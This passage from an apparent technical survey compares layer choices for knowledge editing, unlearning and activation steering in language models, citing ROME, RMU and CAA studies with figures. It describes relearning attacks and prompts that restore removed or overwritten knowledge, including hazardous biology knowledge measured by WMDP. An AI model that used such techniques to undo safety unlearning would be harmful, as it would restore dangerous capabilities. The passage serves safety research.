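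All three scores are best at 1. The third measures, for instance, whether an edit about Paris leaves the model's answers about Marseille unchanged. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 0.02 to 0.80 on the edited prompt, the rewrite score is about 0.80. If it also raises the probability of that answer from 0.02 to 0.12 on the neighbouring prompt, the neighbourhood score is about 0.90.

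Hase and colleagues found that facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were no easier to rewrite there, although they should be if an edit works best where the model stores the fact. The correlation at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while tracing effects alone explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%.

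The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a localization method that sets representations to zero instead of restoring them. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points.

### Five versions of the editing problem

The mismatch may arise because tracing raises the probability of the true answer for a blurred subject, while the standard edit raises the probability of a false answer for a clear one. Hase and colleagues therefore added four versions of the editing problem, some closer to tracing. Their running example was the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. The table gives the share of variation in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explains, and the percentage points that tracing adds to it.

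| Version | Goal of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Raise "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the answer given for the blurred subject | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Lower "Spain" | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Raise "Spain" | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
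| Fact Forcing | Raise "Spain" for the blurred subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most in Fact Forcing, the version designed to resemble tracing most closely, and only when the edit used fine-tuning. The 3.2 points are statistically significant but have little practical value, because few people need a model to recall a fact about a subject it can't identify. Even in Fact Forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

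The result for Fact Erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help someone delete it. But erasure here only means making the right answer less likely. Removing knowledge so that later training can't bring it back is harder, and locating the mechanism that looks up facts may matter more for that.

### How an edit can override a stored fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Tracing shows where a representation carries information about the answer. An edit succeeds at any layer where changing the weights can lead later layers to a different answer, even if the original fact isn't stored there.

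Hase and colleagues point out a puzzle in their own explanation. Later layers depend on receiving suitable input from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where new information enters. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, by Zhao and colleagues, as showing that arbitrary layer swaps do great damage. Meng and colleagues cite the same study as showing that layers can change places with little effect on behaviour, and conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. Both could be right if only swaps between distant layers do much damage.

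ROME's method partly explains why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. ROME computes a new key and value for whichever layer it edits, and fits the value to the layers that follow, rather than moving a stored fact from one layer to another. A value computed for layer 17 therefore works well there, even though weights copied from layer 5 might be useless.

An experiment on truthfulness also suggests that a good enough search can find edits that work in many places. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units inside attention) in the language model Alpaca-7B. Simple steering vectors made answers more truthful when applied to these heads than when applied to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did just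 as well, so the chosen heads' earlier advantage was partly due to the weakness of the simple steering vectors.

If edits override facts without deleting them, the edited model should process the new answer differently, and the old answer should sometimes return. There is some evidence for both. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL at layer 17 to output Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, "South", from "South Africa", first became the logit lens's top prediction at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the top prediction from layer 24. Editing layer 7, which tracing had identified, gave similar results. This is a single example, but *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports that, across several models and editing methods, attention in the middle-to-late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs in the middle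 layers suppressed the old one.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that carefully written prompts can make edited models revert to their original answers. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) found a similar effect in models edited with MEMIT when a recovery prefix was placed before the prompt. The prefix reduced the measured contribution of the edit by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3, and the original answer regained support in later layers. The method also improves recall in unedited models, which may explain part of the recovery, but the original facts can't have been entirely gone.

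### What the 94.7% measures

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28. The scores at those eight layers differ so little that most of the 94.7% probably comes from the gap between layer 28 and the rest, so the figure isn't proof that success depends heavily on finding the right layer.

Editing layer 28 probably fails because it is GPT-J's last layer, so no later attention can carry a change from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt.

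Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. Paraphrases are a better test because edits work less well on them. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with ROME on GPT-J, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompt but by 74.1 on paraphrases. When Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis with paraphrase scores, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points. With neighbourhood scores, the figures were 1.1% and 0.5 points. Tracing still predicts these scores poorly, but the choice of layer also explains much less of their variation than the headline figure suggests.

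Tracing a single fact may also be too unstable to predict much. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. They give only a few such examples, but if the problem is common, it would weaken any correlation between tracing results and editing success, even if edits did work best where a fact is stored. A fairer test would average the tracing effect over many wordings of each fact. It would also help to know the true location in advance, which *LACUNA* (2026) makes possible for studies of knowledge removal by fixing where a model will store certain data before training on them.

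Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts about simple relations. More complex knowledge may behave differently. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while worked instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15. Its method edits each group of layers separately.

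Testing with short prompts can also exaggerate how well an edit worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) added task instructions to the prompts for Llama 3 8B, as a real application might, and every editing method tested did worse.

### Larger sweeps in newer models

Later work has mostly confirmed that choosing a separate layer for each fact is unnecessary. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a refined version of ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at each layer in turn. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The table gives rewrite accuracy, from 0 to 1, for three of their comparisons, with the layer selected by tracing in the last column.

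| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The first column is an upper limit, since nobody would know in advance which layer was best for a given fact. The best single layer came close to that limit on most datasets, but not for two of the models on WikiBio, which has long texts. Choosing the layer using a tenth of the facts usually gave nearly the same result on the rest. The good layers were similar across datasets but differed between models.

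This casts doubt on methods that still pick a layer for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), for example, picks the layer that responds most strongly to the fact and edits that layer and its two neighbours. The gap on WikiBio suggests such methods could still help if they can predict the right layer.

Datta and colleagues also propose a less compute-intensive way to choose the single layer. For each layer, they calculate the weight changes that would make the old answer more likely and those that would make the new answer more likely. They multiply the two sets of changes element by element, add up the products over a sample of facts, and pick the layer with the highest total. In GPT-2 XL, the layer chosen this way had a better overall score than the traced layer in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and editing method, but the average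 gain was only 1.94%. On WikiBio, it raised rewrite accuracy from 0.689 to 0.748, while a full sweep could reach 0.826. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random, so its averages contain some useful information about a model.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives tracing similar, limited support. In a version of Gemma3 that accepts both images and text, editing the traced layers scored better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. But the last layers are a weak baseline, and a comparison with untraced middle layers would be more informative.

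Success on the edited prompt is now a poor way to choose between layers, because editing almost any layer achieves it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 facts at 160 locations, testing five choices of weights in each of 32 layers. Nearly every location gave close to perfect success on the edited prompts, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way. Performance on paraphrases varied more, peaking around layers 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability in arithmetic, knowledge and translation held up best after edits to later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, reasoning that more training examples can improve paraphrase performance. They chose layer 22 for LLaMA3, layer 23 for Mistral and layer 6 for Qwen.

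The best layer to edit depends on which kind of distortion matters most to the person making the edit. *LSTMem* (2026) edited three bands of eight layers in Qwen3.5-2B. Recall of the new facts improved with depth, but interference with unrelated facts grew sharply, and the middle band gave the best balance. Hase and colleagues measured whether GPT-J could still describe the edited subject in general terms, and found that editing later layers was generally better on that measure.

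Tracing also points to different sites in newer models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention layers contributed more to recall than MLPs in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Yet Yang and colleagues chose a location in an MLP for their larger Qwen model, another sign that edits can work away from the traced site. Further training can also move the site. According to *Moir* (2026), the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests.

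Later fine-tuning also matters when choosing which layer to edit, because an edit is most at risk when fine-tuning changes the same layer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) describes an experiment that edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned five layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10. When fine-tuning changed only the layers after 40, the edited facts lasted as well as facts the model already knew. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning only the edited layers can remove more edits than fine-tuning the whole model.

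No study so far has shown that tracing can pick the best layer for an individual fact. Tracing is more useful for choosing the token. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) used tracing and then tested edits in two models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the last token of the subject, where edits also worked best. Edits placed after the subject were far less successful. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers that overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers for each model with a sweep.

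## Removing knowledge: layer, strength and what comes back

Editing replaces one answer with another. Removing knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, is harder to judge because a model that stops giving an answer may still hold the information. Developers want to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous technical knowledge, ideally without harming the model's other abilities. The strength of the intervention, rather than its depth, explains much of the pattern in a 2024 layer sweep of a widely used method, where removal seemed to work only in early layers.

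### Pushing a representation toward a random vector

The method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a model until its hidden representation of unwanted text, at one chosen layer l, turns into a meaningless vector. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as the sum of two terms:

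forget term = average of ‖h_l(x) − c·u‖² over unwanted texts x

retain term = α · (average of ‖h_l(y) − h⁰_l(y)‖² over other texts y)

Here h_l is the representation in the model being trained, and h⁰_l is the one in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and c sets the length of the target. The retain term penalises any change in the representations of other texts, with a large weight α (1,200 in these experiments). Training changes only layer l and the two layers before it.

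After training, the later layers receive nearly the same vector for every unwanted text, so they get little information about what a particular text says. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that the model became less confident in the words it produced and that its answers were wrong or nonsensical.

The training texts were biology papers and passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, with Wikipedia articles as the other texts. The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity on which guessing scores 25%. Before removal, the 32-layer model Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly. RMU at layer 7 reduced this to 28.8%, while the score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

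### A sweep at fixed strength

Huu-Tien and colleagues then kept c at 6.5 and moved the intervention through layers 3 to 31 of Zephyr. Removal worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. This doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge is stored in the first third of the network, or that later layers act too late to block it.

But they also measured the length of the representations. In the early layers, the representations of unwanted text were shorter than 6.5 before training and grew toward that length during it. From layer 11 on, they started out longer than 6.5 and their length hardly changed, and the forget term never converged.

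A simplified example with two-number vectors shows why this matters. Let u be (0, 1), and let the representation of an unwanted text be (2, 0) at an early layer and (20, 0) at a late one. Suppose training adds c·u to the representation but can't remove what is already there, because it would have to cancel a different vector for each text.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0) | (20, 0) |
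| After adding 6.5·u | (2, 6.5) | (20, 6.5) |
| New length | 6.8 | 21.0 |
| Change in direction | 73° | 18° |

As in the experiment, the short vector grows to a length of about 6.5 and the long one barely changes. Each later layer rescales its input before using it, so direction matters more than length. The random part overwhelms the original information at the early layer, but most of that information survives at the late layer.

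### Scaling the strength to the layer

Adaptive RMU, which Huu-Tien and colleagues propose as a remedy, makes the target's length proportional to the original representation's:

c = β · ‖h⁰_l(x)‖

They tried values of β from 2 to 10 and report results for β = 5. With that value, the targets in the example would have lengths of 10 and 100, and both vectors would turn by 79°. In Zephyr, scaling cut biology accuracy by a further 15.6% on average at layers 11 to 31, compared with the fixed c. It also cut accuracy by a further 13.1% at layers 3 to 10, so c = 6.5 was not the best setting there either.

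They repeated the scaled sweep in three other models. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions at selected layers, with the MMLU score in brackets. Where removal succeeds, biology accuracy is near 25 and the MMLU score is close to the one in the top row.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 64.8 (60.0) | 71.2 (62.0) | 67.3 (58.7) |
| 3 | 65.0 (60.1) | 46.4 (60.7) | 28.0 (54.5) |
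| 5 | 35.2 (59.4) | 28.2 (59.7) | 27.6 (54.9) |
| 7 | 26.1 (56.5) | 29.3 (60.0) | 26.3 (55.7) |
| 10 | 27.1 (53.7) | 65.1 (61.8) | 26.1 (47.4) |
| 15 | 27.2 (47.7) | 44.4 (60.9) | 25.4 (44.9) |
| 17 | 30.3 (45.4) | 35.5 (61.3) | 27.4 (56.7) |
| 21 | 41.0 (59.3) | 33.7 (60.8) | 42.0 (58.1) |
| 25 | 39.2 (59.4) | 69.6 (61.9) | 57.5 (58.6) |
| 31 | 64.8 (60.1) | 70.4 (62.1) | 66.0 (58.2) |

Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the Mistral column is the closest comparison with the first sweep. When the strength is scaled, removal still works at layer 17, well past the point where the fixed-strength sweep failed. The boundary between layers 10 and 11 was therefore not the edge of the region that stores the model's biology knowledge.

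Depth still matters. At layer 31 the intervention did almost nothing in any of the three models, even though its strength relative to the representation was the same as at other layers. This may be because training used papers and the test used questions. Representations near the output mostly concern the next word, so scrambling them on papers may not affect the choice between answers A and D.

Individual entries may be unreliable. In Yi-6B, accuracy was 26.1% at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9, and in Llama-3-8B it was 60.8% at layer 20, 33.7% at layer 21 and 59.3% at layer 22. These jumps look more like runs that failed to converge than differences between neighbouring layers, but one figure per layer isn't enough to tell. Some low scores also reflect general damage to the model. At layer 11 of Mistral, biology accuracy fell to 27.6%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, to 35.1%.

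The texts used in the retain term can matter more than the layer. When Huu-Tien and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia articles with harmless texts from the same fields as the unwanted ones, Adaptive RMU removed almost nothing from Zephyr at most layers. Biology accuracy fell below 30% only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU also fell from 58.1% to about 30%. The two sets of biology texts shared much of their vocabulary, so the forget and retain terms were probably pulling similar representations in opposite directions.

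### Shallow, middle or deep?

Later studies disagree about the best depth. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compared RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B (their numbering runs to 33, although the model has 32 layers). The unwanted material was a set of facts about fictitious authors from a benchmark called TOFU. Instead of only testing the finished models, they estimated at each training step what the removal was doing to the model's predictions:

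gradient effect = (gradient of the prediction error on a set of texts) · (gradient of the removal loss)

The dot denotes the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. When it is negative, a step that reduces the removal loss increases the prediction error. A good method should therefore make the dot product strongly negative on the unwanted texts and zero or above on the others.

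The middle layer seemed the best of the three, though removal there still harmed the model's performance on other texts about as much as on the unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues chose layer 21 for their main experiments. They also found that RMU was very sensitive to its strength setting, c, and that a bad value could even work against removal. The comparison covered only three layers, and a different strength might have changed their order.

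Other methods work best at earlier layers. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) modifies the MLP of a single layer to redirect a concept's representation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, shallower layers generally gave the strongest forgetting, but the very shallowest did less well, perhaps because the model had not yet combined the separate words into the concept. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes steering a Gemma model during inference at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. Steering reduced cybersecurity accuracy most at layer 3 and progressively less at deeper layers. Layer 3 was chosen because of that drop, but a drop on the unwanted questions is not enough to choose a layer, since general damage to the model can also lower accuracy.

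*KUDA* (2026) found that causal tracing, the restoration test that guided the fact-editing methods, gave its highest scores in early layers (3 to 6). Updating those layers removed little knowledge and badly damaged the model's general performance. Updating deeper layers was not reliably better. Tracing still helped somewhat in choosing among the remaining layers, since those where it pointed to MLPs gave a better balance between removing knowledge and preserving general performance than those where it pointed to attention.

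Methods disagree partly because "removing at layer l" means different things in each. RMU changes three layers wherever it is applied. In *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a loss applied at layer l can change every layer up to l. When *TULIP* applied that loss at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B for all the unwanted facts, removal was strongest near the second-to-last layer. Applying the loss deeper also made more layers trainable, so this sweep, like the watermark sweep in CLIP, can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of training more of the network.

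Kim and colleagues argue that no single layer suits every fact. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on all of TOFU's fictitious authors, and another on everything except the 5% of the data they wanted to remove. On the missing facts, the second copy predicted the right next token 61% of the time, since many tokens are easy to guess. When they replaced its representation of the last token with the first copy's from the same layer, accuracy rose to 100%. The transplanted vector must have held the missing information, and the remaining layers could turn it into an answer without having been trained on the facts. The transplant always worked from some layer onward, but that layer varied widely between inputs.

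Their method, TULIP, uses the logit lens to estimate this layer for each input as the earliest one from which the right token remains the top prediction. It then trains the representation at that layer to be perpendicular to the token's row in the unembedding matrix, so that the representation no longer raises the token's logit. TULIP removed knowledge better this way than when applied at the best fixed layer. Kim and colleagues also applied RMU at the layer estimated for each input. They scored removal with a statistical test that compares a model's answers with those of a copy that was never trained on the facts. RMU's score rose from 0.09 to 0.39 (higher is better), with almost no loss on other questions. Both comparisons come from single runs.

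TULIP's advantage over RMU on WMDP is less certain. TULIP reduced Zephyr's biology accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 45.2% in the same team's run of RMU. But Huu-Tien and colleagues had reached 28.8% with RMU on the same model, with a higher MMLU score than TULIP's. Differences in how the two teams set up RMU probably explain much of the gap between their RMU results.

### Retraining on half of the facts

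A low score right after removal is weak evidence that the removal will last, so researchers retrain the model briefly and measure how much knowledge comes back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to study whether the location of an edit affects how long it lasts. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a list of 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or football.

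Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to edit, giving both the same number of trainable weights. The first, output tracing, selects components with a large effect on the final answer. It includes causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching. In Gemma-7B, the selected components were mostly MLPs in later layers. The second method targets the layers where the model retrieves the athlete's sport, a step they call fact lookup. To find these layers, they trained linear probes to read the sport at every layer and chose the MLPs in the range where probe accuracy rose steeply. That range was layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

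When they trained models to forget that all the basketball players play basketball, the location made little difference on the usual prompt but a large difference on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of these players for whom the model still picked basketball.

| Weights trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
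| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After an edit guided by attribution patching, for example, the model never answered "basketball" in the familiar format but chose it from a list 76.7% of the time, so the edit had not fully removed the model's access to the answer.

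For the retraining test, the researchers first edited models to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested the models on the other half. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so correct answers on the second half should come mainly from knowledge that the edit left behind. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

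The probes gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sport they had not edited, then applied them to athletes whose sport they had. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes still detected the old sport almost perfectly in early layers. After fact-lookup edits, they detected the old sport least often and the new one earliest. Part of this difference was inevitable, because editing a later layer can't change what earlier layers compute. The difference still matters for durability, because retraining can give the model a new way to access any information that remains.

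These results qualify the scepticism about localization that followed the work of Hase and colleagues, who measured only whether edits succeeded immediately. Guo and colleagues agree that tracing is a poor guide, because the edits it guided were often no better than updating the whole model. But a different way of locating knowledge may make edits last longer.

The evidence for that is narrower than the headline figures suggest. In the retraining test, the fact-lookup edits did best, but training the whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection of components was competitive. It is safer to conclude that confining an edit to the components output tracing selects makes it less durable. The advantage of fact lookup over no localization is much less clear. The test also failed to separate the methods on other tasks. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, and when the edit covered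 every player of a sport, all the models regained everything, because retraining on half of the players was enough to teach the general rule.

However, in controlled experiments for *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that identifying and modifying particular weights did not ensure effective removal. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds that a location found before training can be out of date once training has changed the model.

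*LACUNA* helps distinguish whether location doesn't matter or current methods can't find it. It trained models to store invented people's private details in randomly chosen weights, then scored how well each removal method's changes picked out those weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the location scored 0.915, and its model leaked the fewest removed addresses after retraining on other people's details. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, its removal was no more durable than that of the best existing method. The experiment supports precise targeting, but it gives no reason to prefer one layer over another, since the chosen weights were scattered through almost the whole network.

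### How durable is RMU?

Scaling RMU's strength solves the problem in the layer sweep, but it doesn't make removal last. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that modest retraining restored 27 percentage points of WMDP accuracy in a Llama-3.1-8B model treated with RMU, and 30 points in one treated with Adaptive RMU. Some other models regained little, but only because removal had ruined their general abilities. A retraining score therefore needs a distortion score beside it to distinguish lasting removal from general damage.

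*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares RMU with confining the unwanted knowledge to designated weights during training. After RMU, a model needed at most 50 steps of fine-tuning to match a model trained on all the data at predicting the unwanted text. A model trained with the confinement method needed 350 steps, as did a model that had never seen most of that text.

Whether the knowledge comes back also depends on the retraining data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from or related to the unwanted topic fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. Retraining on biology even restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which would be unlikely if RMU had erased both. Instead, the model had probably learned a shared response to unwanted topics, and retraining undid it.

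There is less evidence on which layer gives the most durable removal. *PrivUn* (2026) finds that changes near the output leave private information in the hidden layers, and recommends moderate changes in the middle of the network, anchored at layer 20. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) instead favours layers 23 and 32. Its method trains the representation at one layer to resist small disturbances. When that layer was in the middle or near the end of the network, less of the text removed from a set of books came back. Early layers risked a drop in general performance after a little retraining. This is compatible with the advantage of early layers in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, because making a representation stable is a different intervention from changing where a model looks up a fact.

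In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a small model learned a secret, which researchers then suppressed. Which weights they edited made almost no difference. Retraining on the secret brought it back in one to three steps in every case, and a probe could read it perfectly throughout. But an unedited model took two steps on the same test. Retraining on the removed information teaches it again, so this test is a poor measure of what remained. Testing on facts left out of the retraining, as Guo and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

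Durability may also depend on which directions an intervention changes within a layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that ordinary RMU mostly changes the directions along which representations already vary most, and that retraining easily reverses such changes. Its variant replaces the forget term with

average of ‖P(h_l(x)) − c·u‖² over unwanted texts x

where P keeps only the directions with little variation. Two removals at the same layer, with the same c, could then differ in how long they last.

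## Steering a behaviour: one layer for every prompt, or a layer for each

A developer who edits a fact or removes knowledge has to commit to a layer, because the change stays in the weights. A steering vector acts only while the model runs, so the developer can add it at a different layer for each prompt. In 2026, researchers trained a small network to pick the layer for each prompt. On new prompts, this made steering 19% more effective in one language model and 12% in another. Picking the best layer for each prompt in hindsight had suggested gains of 55% and 86%.

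### The usual sweep

Most steering research uses one layer for all prompts. To choose a layer for contrastive activation addition (CAA), their difference-of-means method, Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector at every layer of the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. They added and subtracted each vector at its own layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked at similar depths for all seven behaviours, around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies the same procedure to refusal, testing every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models.

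A layer that works well for most behaviours can have little effect on another. At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to be modified) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector at the same layer was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

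Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their sweep used the same multiplier at every layer even though representations grow in norm with depth, so using a different multiplier for each layer might have changed which layer performed best. They also chose the layer on the same 50 questions they used to report the results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen layer performs.

The vector was less specific to its layer than the recipe implies. The vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, with an even larger effect at some earlier ones. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may have already used the relevant information by then, so changing it comes too late.

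### Steerability

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 sets of questions about behaviours and personality traits. They ran the sweep on one part of the data and the final tests on another. The best layer was similar for many of the sets, so they used layer 13 of 32 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of 40 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

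To compare prompts, they needed a score for each one. Every question has two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. The model's preference for that answer at steering strength a is

m(a) = log p(target answer) − log p(other answer)

Steerability, which Gadgil and colleagues later adopted as their measure of graded control, is the slope of the line fitted to m against a. Tan and colleagues use seven strengths that average zero, so the slope is simply

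steerability = Σ a·m(a) / Σ a²

The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for one prompt.

| Strength a | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference m(a) | −2.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The products a·m(a) add up to 9.8 and the squares a² add up to 7, so the steerability is 9.8/7 = 1.4. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by e^1.4, or about four. Without steering, the other answer is more likely, and the target answer overtakes it somewhere between strengths of 0 and 0.5.

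Steerability measures how strongly the preference responds, not whether the answer changes. A prompt with the same slope but a starting preference of −5 would still get the other answer at a strength of 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Tan and colleagues found negative steerability for almost half of the prompts in several sets. An average can hide this. If half the prompts had a steerability of 3 and the rest −1, the average would be 1, which would look like moderate success.

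Part of the problem came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B, or Yes as often as No. Even so, vectors often worked better for one of the two answers, and which one differed between behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds two properties that predict success. Vectors work better when the differences from individual pairs of prompts point in similar directions, and when the representations of the two kinds of answer form clearly separate groups.

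### The best layer with hindsight

If a vector backfires on some prompts at one layer, it might work on them at another. Gadgil and colleagues tested this with 13 of the behaviours and the same two models. Each behaviour has 1,000 questions, on subjects such as narcissism, openness or accepting a new goal. For each behaviour, they first found the fixed layer with the highest average steerability, then the best layer for each prompt.

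Choosing the best layer for each prompt, instead of one fixed layer for every prompt, raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. The best layers included early, middle and late ones.

These figures describe an oracle, which picks the layer for each prompt after every layer has been scored on it. It can't do worse than the fixed layer, even if most differences between layers come from quirks of wording that would disappear if the prompt were rephrased. With 32 or 40 layers, one will often score better by luck. The oracle's gain is therefore an upper limit, and a fair test has to use a method that predicts the layer without those scores.

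### Why two inputs can need different layers

Gadgil and colleagues also prove that the best layer can depend on the input, by constructing a tiny network in which it does. Each hidden representation has two numbers. Layer 1 looks up the input's vector, and layer 2 replaces any negative number in it with zero. If the result is (p, q), the score for the target behaviour works out as

score = 2p + f(q) − 1

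where f(q) is 0 at q = 0, falls to −3 for q between 4 and 12, returns to 0 at q = 16, and reaches 3 at q = 20. CAA gives the vector (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The table follows two of the four possible inputs.

| | Input X | Input Y |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at layer 1 | (0, −8) | (0, 16) |
| Vector after layer 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |
| Score without steering | −1 | −1 |
| After steering at layer 1 | (1, 0), score 1 | (1, 10), score −2 |
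| After steering at layer 2 | (1, 4), score −2 | (1, 20), score 4 |

Steering at layer 1 makes X's second number more negative, but layer 2 turns it into zero, so only the helpful change to the first number remains. Steering X at layer 2 comes after this zeroing and moves the second number into the dip. Layer 2 is the better choice for Y, because steering at layer 1 lowers 16 to 10, which is in the dip, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 20, beyond the dip. In both cases, steering at the wrong layer makes the behaviour worse than not steering.

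The example depends on the dip, because if the behaviour score were a linear function of the network's outputs, layer 2 would be best for every input. Gadgil and colleagues argue that real behaviours are unlikely to be linear, because training for next-word prediction doesn't target them directly. The proof shows that different inputs can need different layers, but only experiments can show how often this happens in a real model.

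### Predicting the layer from the prompt

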